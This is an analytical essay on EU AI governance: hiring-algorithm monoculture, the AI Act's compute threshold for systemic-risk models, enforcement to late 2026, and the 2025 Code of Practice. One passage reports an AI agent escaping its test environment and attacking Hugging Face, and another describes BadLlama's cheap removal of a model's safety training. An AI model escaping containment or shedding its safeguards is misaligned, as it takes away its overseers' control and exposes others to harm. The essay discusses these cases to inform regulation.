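Taleb and colleagues did not write about hiring software, so applying their test to it is an extrapolation. Suppose the ranking tool marks applicants down for employment gaps and rejects thousands of parents who stayed at home with small children. Each rejection harms one applicant and her household, but it does not make the tool reject the next applicant. The total harm is the sum of many separate losses, each small compared with the total. The employer can also switch off the tool, correct it and review the applications again, and a court can award compensation.

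Some of the losses will be permanent for the people who suffer them. A musician who misses her city orchestra's only vacancy in ten years may never get another chance. But her loss is private, so it does not count under the ruin test.

The hiring tool therefore belongs in the cell of their table for local exposure and thin tails, which they label "Safe". The label is unfortunate here, because it means only that the harm will not bring down the system everyone depends on. Software can illegally discriminate against many people for years and still be safe in this sense. The Act's high-risk tier is for harms of this kind, which are too serious to ignore but leave time to find and correct mistakes.

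### When many employers use one vendor

This verdict assumes that employers make different mistakes. If they all use the same tool, an applicant whom it misjudges may be rejected by every employer. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that take turns hiring the best remaining candidate according to either their own private ranking or one that a single vendor sells to all of them. It shows that the firms can make worse hires overall if they all use the vendor's ranking, even when it is more accurate than any private one, because separate rankings do not repeat each other's errors.

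This can happen even if the tools are not identical. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that outcomes will become more alike whenever systems share components. If so, even rival hiring tools would produce more similar outcomes when they use the same training data or underlying model.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence from real hiring. It uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software assessed applicants through online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least fifty of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as processing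 speed and willingness to take risks, and pymetrics reused the results if they applied for another job within 330 days. On average, its models did not recommend 41.8% of a position's applicants. The study counts these people as rejected because employers rarely considered them further.

If employers decide independently, the chance that all of them reject an applicant is the product of their separate rejection rates. With a rate of 41.8% everywhere, about 3% of people who apply for four positions would be rejected for all of them, and about 0.02% of those who apply for ten. The actual shares were 10% and 4%. (This arithmetic is only approximate, because rejection rates differed between positions. Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rates and still found far more people with no recommendation than chance would produce.)

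For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. This contrast is weaker evidence against the vendor than it seems, because the economists designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to turn down. Real applicants differ in ability, and even employers deciding independently would agree about some of them. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality and acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about shared rejections.

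Some of the overlap comes from the vendor, since 42 of its models served more than one company and gave the same person the same score at each. The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and received results for 939 people. None was rejected by every model, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52. But people don't apply everywhere, and when the simulation limited them to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied to, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected by all of them to below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the decisions had been independent.

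These figures may not apply to a tool that reads CVs with a language model, and few people in the data made ten applications (the average was 1.24). Still, the study shows that a person can receive the same judgement repeatedly while believing that each application is a fresh chance.

The study shows reach rather than contagion, because the rejections have a common cause and do not cause one another. An insurer's model would not have scored the applicant any higher if a bank's model had recommended her, since both scores come from her performance in the same games. An outage at HireVue, a vendor that served more than 60% of the Fortune 100 (the largest US companies by revenue) in 2023, would also be a case of reach. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a long failure there could delay hiring at thousands of employers, but the vendor would cause each delay directly.

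They do describe one process in which rejection leads to more rejection. Employers are less willing to interview people who have been out of work for a long time, so a run of early refusals can bring later ones, even from employers that use no algorithm. The effect can build over one person's career, but it doesn't spread to other applicants. A feedback loop inside a company is also possible. If pymetrics trained a new model on employees whom an older model had selected, the new model could reproduce the older one's pattern of selection. The study did not test for this, and the loop would not by itself spread to companies with other models.

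Dependence on one vendor thus makes the harm worse, but not potentially ruinous. It can exclude an applicant from a whole line of work instead of a single job, but employers could still change vendors or consider applicants by other means. The Act's use tiers don't account for this dependence, so a ranking tool is high-risk whether one employer uses it or 156 do.

Examining each use separately can reveal discrimination in particular jobs that a vendor's totals conceal, as the study's results on race show. American regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the most successful group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions together, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position on its own, 10.6% of positions failed the test for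 Black applicants. If those positions had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. Finding the repeated rejections, however, required looking at several employers together.

### Uses or models: the negotiation of 2021 to 2023

The hiring tool and the spam filter illustrate the case for the European Commission's original proposal of April 2021, which regulated uses of AI but not models. The same technique can do serious harm in one product and hardly any in another, so rules for uses burden only the products that need them. A list of sensitive decisions also doesn't have to change whenever engineers invent a new kind of model. But the approach assumes that the provider knows what its system is for, and a general-purpose model can be used for almost anything.

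National governments had begun to address this problem before ChatGPT made it widely known. The Council, which represents them, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. It reasoned that a firm can't fully document or repair technology it did not build, so it proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. But the requirements were written for products with a known purpose, and the governments thought it too early to apply them directly. They wanted the Commission to consult, study the likely effects and settle the details in a later act. Providers that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions would have been exempt.

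The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for "foundation models", whatever their eventual use. Its negotiating text, in the copy by Digital Policy Alert, defined these partly by their training "on broad data at scale". Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and register their models. Members of the Parliament argued that a flaw in such a model passes into the many products other firms build on it, and that those firms often lack both the access to find the flaw and the bargaining power to have it fixed. The text also defined a "significant risk" partly by how long its effects last and whether it can affect many people, a definition the final Act does not include.

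In November 2023, when the talks were almost over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications. For the models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish descriptions of their models' capabilities and limitations, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments feared that untested rules would hold back European companies competing with richer American ones. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were both prominent young developers.

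Their argument fits the hiring tool well, since a language model doesn't reject job applicants until someone builds it into a product that ranks them. It fits less well when the error originates in the model. Suppose twenty vendors build hiring tools on one language model that undervalues foreign qualifications. Each vendor can test its own tool and perhaps correct for the bias, but none can retrain the model for the other nineteen. Supporters of binding rules also objected that codes without penalties would leave the legal burden on these downstream firms, many of them small.

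The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023. They kept the use tiers and added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models with systemic risk. They also kept codes, which providers could use to show that they comply with binding law rather than to replace it. The ranking tool stayed in the high-risk tier, and the provider of the language model inside it now has to give the tool's developer technical information about the model.

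## Large language models: how the Act sorts models by training compute

The provider of a language model has the same duties whether its customers build hiring tools or spam filters. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, tell downstream firms what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Whether a model is in that class depends mainly on its training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Engineers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations.

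### From a compute estimate to a legal class

Under Article 51(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Officials are supposed to assess capabilities with benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and other technical tools. But the Commission had not specified these tools when it issued guidelines in July 2025, so in practice the first condition depends on a presumption in Article 51(2). A model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

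Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has to report its own model within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition or the day it becomes known that it will. This usually becomes known beforehand, because training a model this large requires reserving chips far in advance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should therefore estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting for as long as it develops the model, since later training may push the total over. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

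A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the best models despite its compute, perhaps because the training went badly. The provider bears the burden of proof and should send benchmark results, or forecast results if training is still under way. The Commission will look for arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The stricter duties apply while it considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

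In principle, a provider may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission has left little room for this argument. It does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the class, because it regards them as ways to manage a risk that is still there. Taleb and colleagues are more lenient, since they accept barriers that keep failures local.

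### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can use the second route on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It must then consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Several concern the model's design and training: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Another concerns what the model can do, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The remaining criteria concern the model's reach: its number of registered end users and its impact on the internal market, which is presumed to be high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

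A model with more than 10,000 business users enters the class only if the Commission decides that it should. Suppose 12,000 accountancy firms license a modest general-purpose model and use it mostly to sort invoices. The model would have the presumed impact, but officials could reasonably leave it out of the class, since a misfiled invoice is easy to correct. The number of registered users is also a poor measure when a company publishes its model for download, because people can share copies without registering. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined this criterion in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

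A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission may designate the model anyway and fine the provider.

### The duties and when they begin

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level (the Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out which ones), report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Providers of open-source models are normally exempt from some documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk.

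The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. From then on, a provider that intends to sell the model in the EU must assess and reduce the model's risks. If the same provider later works on the model further, for example by fine-tuning or compressing it, the Commission still counts it as the same model.

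It makes sense for the rules to start this early, because a model can do harm before its release. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes how an agent based on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Rules that started on the day of sale would not cover a similar accident with an unreleased model.

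### Counting the operations

The guidelines' general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Pre-training and fine-tuning count, and so does generating synthetic training data that isn't public. If a provider has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. Safety tests don't count, because they measure the model without improving it. Failed experiments don't count either if only the staff learned from them. The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%.

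For many language models, the count comes down to a short formula. During training, a computer runs each token (a word or part of a word) through the model's parameters. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With P parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore:

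C ≈ 6 × P × D

Two models from 2024, both now well behind the frontier, show how the formula works. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B that July. Its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports the same figure. This is nearly four times the threshold, so an error of 30% would not bring the model under it.

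The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, so only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model far over the threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. For other designs, the provider has to count the operations that the computers actually perform, so the estimate should include only the active parameters.

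The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware. The provider multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed it reached on average. DeepSeek reports about 2.8 million chip-hours. If each chip had a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the Commission's figure for a closely related chip, and ran at half that speed, the total would be about 5.0 × 10^24. This is half as high again as the first estimate but still under the threshold. (The check is rough, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at a lower precision, at which such chips run faster.)

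The two models had similar abilities. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5 and Llama 88.6 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. On a set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.2 and Llama 73.8. Even if DeepSeek's tests favoured its own model, the presumption covers Llama but not a comparable model trained with less than a tenth of the compute. The Commission could still designate DeepSeek-V3 under Annex XIII. In either case, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

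The weakest counting rule concerns distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps to train a smaller "student". The compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher with 400 billion parameters, then has it write a trillion tokens of private training text. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's total. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on five trillion tokens adds another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold, although its abilities derive partly from a model trained with five times the threshold. The company may have to notify the Commission about the teacher, but it could sell the student without that model entering the stricter class, unless the Commission designated it.

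### When a customer becomes a provider

Many firms adapt models that other companies have trained. The Commission treats such a firm as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the adaptation took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for presuming systemic risk. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the test uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's rough criterion for a general-purpose model, which is that it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can produce language, images or video. A firm that exceeds the limit when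 adapting a model with systemic risk becomes responsible for a model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this criterion. It argues for a relative measure because larger models need more compute to learn the same thing, so a fixed threshold would be too easy to reach when modifying a large model. That is reasonable if the concern is new abilities, but a modification can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. The change added no new knowledge, but the modified model would answer harmful requests that the original refused. Such a modification can change the systemic risk while using only a tiny fraction of the compute set by the one-third threshold. The Commission could still hold the modifier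 responsible, since the threshold is only indicative, but a firm that reads the guidelines would not expect it to.

### What training compute predicts

A provider knows a model's training compute early, so a regulator can act before release without waiting for an evaluation of the finished model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the measure partly for this reason. They add that it is easy to quantify, that outsiders can verify it and that it correlates with capability and risk. Verification can take little effort because large training runs leave traces in chip orders and cloud invoices. A company running 10,000 chips of the kind in the estimate above at half speed would need about 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. At two dollars per chip-hour, the price that DeepSeek assumes, the run would cost about $11 million, so the threshold also spares most small firms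 the expense of safety evaluations.

The link between training compute and capability comes from research on scaling laws, which found that language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers add parameters and data. Specific abilities, such as writing malware or planning a chemical synthesis, improve much less regularly. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and concludes that thresholds in their current form are likely to fail.

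Hooker points to newer small models that outperform older large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The gap in compute is much smaller because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10^24, roughly five times as much. The example is therefore stronger evidence against measuring models by parameter count than by training compute, though it counts against both because the better model used less compute.

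Better algorithms make such reversals routine. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP of training compute today will take an eighth as much in two years, and a model trained with that smaller amount will fall below a threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP.

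LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists reinforcement learning, along with efficiency and distillation, among the developments that undermine compute thresholds. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. The objection is weaker for reinforcement learning than for distillation, because the guidelines count computation that improves the model, including this training. However, an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model's reasoning more than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total compute can differ widely in reasoning ability.

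GPT-5 may be an example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of AI models, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. Epoch thought OpenAI gained more from extra reinforcement learning than it would have from a larger pre-training run, and expected totals to rise again with later models. Both models probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the lower total would not have changed GPT-5's legal class. The difference could still matter if a provider contested the classification, because the Commission then considers how far a model's total exceeds the threshold.

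Compute used while running a model is harder to accommodate. Many language models now give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, and that work is not training. A user who applies a thousand times as much compute to one question may get an answer that otherwise only a much larger model could give, but the training compute in the provider's notification stays the same. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, discusses how a shift of compute from training to use would weaken rules based on training compute. The expense limits how many people can use such an ability, but this gives little protection if one well-funded group is enough to do the damage.

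None of the alternatives is clearly better as a first filter. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but officials can run them only on a finished model, companies can train for them, and they stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" in the guidelines and says that it will keep looking for other criteria. The preamble, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, sets a higher standard by requiring thresholds to be "strong predictors" of capability and the associated systemic risk, and it presents individual designation as a complement to them. The evidence supports the weaker claim that very high compute is a good reason to examine a model, though a model's low compute is not enough reason to ignore it.

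### "Most advanced" as a moving line

The Commission confirms in its guidelines that the standard for high-impact capabilities, the level of the most advanced models, has no fixed value. But the threshold for presuming that a model meets this standard stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. As training runs grow, more and more models that are not among the most advanced will pass this threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028.

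Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, which it adopts by itself but which the Parliament or the Council can block. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold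 a looming test*, wrote that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would solve only half the problem. It would exclude Llama 3.1 405B and leave officials with fewer unremarkable models to supervise. But DeepSeek-V3, and any dangerous model trained as efficiently, would fall below the threshold by a factor of thirty instead of three. Updating the criteria for designation would help more with efficient models, so the Commission's order of priorities is a little surprising.

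The Commission could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier number. Companies often keep their compute totals secret, but the Commission receives them in notifications and could calculate the threshold. The drawback is that a model could drop out of the class merely because someone else had trained one with more compute.

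A moving threshold is easier to defend if the concern is the additional danger a model creates. Once people can get a stronger model elsewhere, an attacker gains little from the older one, and the public has had time to prepare. This argument works fairly well for hacking, since software companies can fix the weaknesses an older model can find. It works badly for dangers such as instructions for making a pathogen, which remain just as useful to a terrorist after a better model appears.

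The rules also seem to treat equally capable models differently depending on their age. When a provider contests the presumption, the Commission compares its model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A provider that trains a model in 2027 that only matches the leading models of 2025 can argue that its model is no longer advanced. But a provider that notified the Commission of an equally capable model in 2025 has no obvious way to make that argument later. It must present its case with the notification, and only providers of models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII have the right to a reassessment every six months. On this reading, the older model's provider would keep the stricter duties, while the newer model's provider might avoid them.

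### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties in the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict access to them. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The staff is small for an industry of this size. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counted 38 people in the team that the EU presented on 31 July.

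The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers and saw the process first-hand, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, possibly because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, made them public that weekend.

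More than 30 companies received requests, but this figure is not a count of companies under examination for systemic risk. Boursorama reports only that the requests covered both safety and copyright. According to Mondaq, the thirty-odd companies had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, while questions about safety and security went separately to a second group. The Commission did not name the companies in that second group, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. This is consistent with Mätzler's statement that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

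In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not mean a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list, designated any model under Annex XIII or changed the threshold. Without a list, a company that wants to know whether someone else's model it builds on is in the class has to rely on what the provider discloses or on estimates like the ones for Llama and DeepSeek.

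### Compute and the ruin test

If the ruin test is extended to AI models, compute thresholds are open to objection even if compute predicts capability perfectly, because training compute doesn't measure how harm could spread or whether anyone could undo it. Suppose a hospital runs a model on an isolated computer to summarise patient records, and a software company lets the same model write and install programs on machines across the internet. The training compute is the same in both cases. A mistake at the hospital may injure patients, but one failure could easily cause others only at the software company.

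Compute is equally uninformative about irreversibility. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, whereas one that publishes the model's parameters cannot recall the copies. Meta and DeepSeek both published theirs, so both releases were irreversible, though only one of the models is over the threshold. (An irreversible release need not lead to irreversible harm, of course, and neither of these has come close to ruining anything.)

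Heim and Koessler answer this kind of objection by arguing that a compute threshold should only select models for closer examination, and should not be used alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Similarly, a tax office may audit large companies more often than small ones because missed errors there cost the most, without treating size itself as fraud. Under the Act, a model that reaches the threshold comes to the Commission's attention, and its provider must then assess the actual risks under Article 55.

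This answer works well for models above the compute threshold, but less well for models below it. A tax office can overlook some small companies because the losses are limited and it can collect the money later. If a harm could be ruinous, missing even one model might be unacceptable. The Commission's power to designate models exists partly for such cases, but officials have to notice a dangerous model before they can use it, and a low compute figure gives them no reason to look. For models above the threshold, the search for contagion and irreversible harm depends on what the provider's risk assessment has to cover, which the Act leaves largely to the Code of Practice.

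## The 2025 Code of Practice: which large-scale harms providers must assess

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice turns the Act's one-sentence definition of systemic risk into a procedure for companies. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months, and the European Commission published the whole Code on 10 July 2025. The chapter is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while the other two, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. Providers that sign and follow the Safety and Security chapter can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, reproduces the text online as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

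In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Neither DeepSeek nor Meta was on the list. Meta had announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to a commentary by the law firm UGGC Avocats. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate their compliance by other means. UGGC Avocats adds that the Commission has announced stricter checks on these companies.

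### From a definition to a decision

A provider that signs first writes a general policy, called a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess systemic risks and which ones it will accept. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research group that tests AI models, gives an idea of what such a policy looks like. The provider then takes each model through five stages, at the latest before putting it on the market:

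1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose and writes scenarios for how each might come about.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, gathering outside information and estimating the probability and severity of the harm.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards or holds the model back, and then repeats the earlier stages.
5. It sends the AI Office a report that explains the results and the reasons for going ahead.

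Four "specified" risks are on the list for every model in the class:

- The first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for example because a model makes it much easier for an amateur to produce a weapon.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
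- Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

A provider must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and threats to animal welfare. The provider decides which of these risks are systemic for its model, but it must treat the four specified risks as systemic.

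In the risk analysis, the provider's tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended so that testers can find unexpected behaviour. The final estimate can be much less precise, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or just the label "moderate".

The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on sale, but it does not have to approve the model first. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and an interim report gives the reasons for proceeding. After release, the provider monitors how people use the model and generally updates the report on its most capable models every six months. It also reports serious incidents, with a first report due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious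 cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

### The characteristics of a systemic risk

Appendix 1.2 of the Code helps providers decide whether a risk outside the specified four is systemic. It repeats the three elements of Article 3(65) (specificity to high-impact capabilities, market impact and propagation) as "essential" characteristics. It then adds six "contributing" characteristics:

- The risk increases with the model's capabilities, or appears only at the frontier.
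- The risk increases with the model's reach.
- The harm can happen so quickly that it outpaces attempts to limit it.
- The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The harm is permanent, or undoing it would take extraordinary effort, resources or time.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionately large harm.

The Code comes closest to the idea of ruin in this list, which includes chain reactions and irreversibility. Neither appears in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Disproportionate harm from a few events resembles a fat tail, but the harm is large relative to its cause, whereas in a fat tail the largest loss is large relative to the total of all losses.

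These six characteristics matter less than their wording suggests. A risk can be systemic without any of them, and the Code does not specify how many are enough or how to weigh them. Providers must assess the four specified risks whether or not the characteristics are present. When a provider later decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", but no rule requires a stricter standard for permanent harm than for repairable harm.

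### The Code and the ruin test, row by row

Taleb and his co-authors have not applied their test to the Code, so the comparison below is an extrapolation from their 2014 paper.

| | Code of Practice | Ruin test |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads, and how | A model's impact spreads down the value chain; chain reactions count but are not necessary | Harm spreads through the connections of a system until it can reach all of it |
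| Is the harm bounded? | The impact must be significant, but may have a limit | The harm is fat-tailed and could destroy the whole system |
| Reversibility | Irreversibility helps to make a risk systemic | Irreversibility is necessary |
| Burden of proof | The provider must justify why the risk is acceptable | The proposer must show with near-certainty that the action is safe |
| Evidence | Model tests, incident records, forecasts and expert opinion | The structure of the system; a clean record is not enough |
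| After a positive finding | Reduce the risk, and proceed once it is acceptable | Do not proceed without proof of safety or barriers that keep failures local |

Neither the Code nor the ruin-based approach makes the regulator prove that a product is dangerous before its developer has to act. The Code requires the provider to justify releasing the model in detail and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The two approaches differ in what the developer has to prove, because a provider can honestly show that a risk is low enough by its own criteria without coming close to proving that a catastrophe is impossible.

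The Code's preamble mentions the precautionary principle, especially for risks that scientists cannot yet assess completely. The only consequence stated there is that providers should consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. Providers also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far. Both measures are precautionary in that they involve looking ahead, but neither changes how providers decide whether to proceed.

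A provider following the Code mostly studies its model, whereas the ruin test requires evidence about the system that the model might damage. For example, if a model can help design a virus, laboratory tests can show how much it helps a biologist, but how far the virus would spread depends on air traffic, immunity and hospitals. The Code allows for such evidence by listing the vulnerability of the environment as a possible source of risk. However, a provider must define its risk tiers, the levels at which it adds safeguards, by what the model can do.

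### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the Code, a provider may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable by criteria that it writes itself. Otherwise, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. The Code sets no maximum probability of disaster. It also does not make any tier a permanent stopping point, so a provider whose model reaches the highest tier can define another above it.

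Two providers with equally capable models could therefore reach different decisions. One might give access only to vetted users, while the other might train its model to refuse dangerous requests and release it to everyone. Taleb and colleagues would object to both decisions if the danger was ruin and neither provider could show that its safeguards would contain it.

Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers make important judgements about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Her objection is stronger for disclosure to the public than for disclosure to the AI Office, because signatories must explain their criteria to the Office and keep a record of key decisions in case it asks, but they publish only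 summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Code also tries to ensure that the people who build a model are not the only ones who judge it. It presumes that a provider has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates monitoring from overseeing, owning and auditing the risk. This independence makes the company's criteria harder to ignore, but does not make them stricter.

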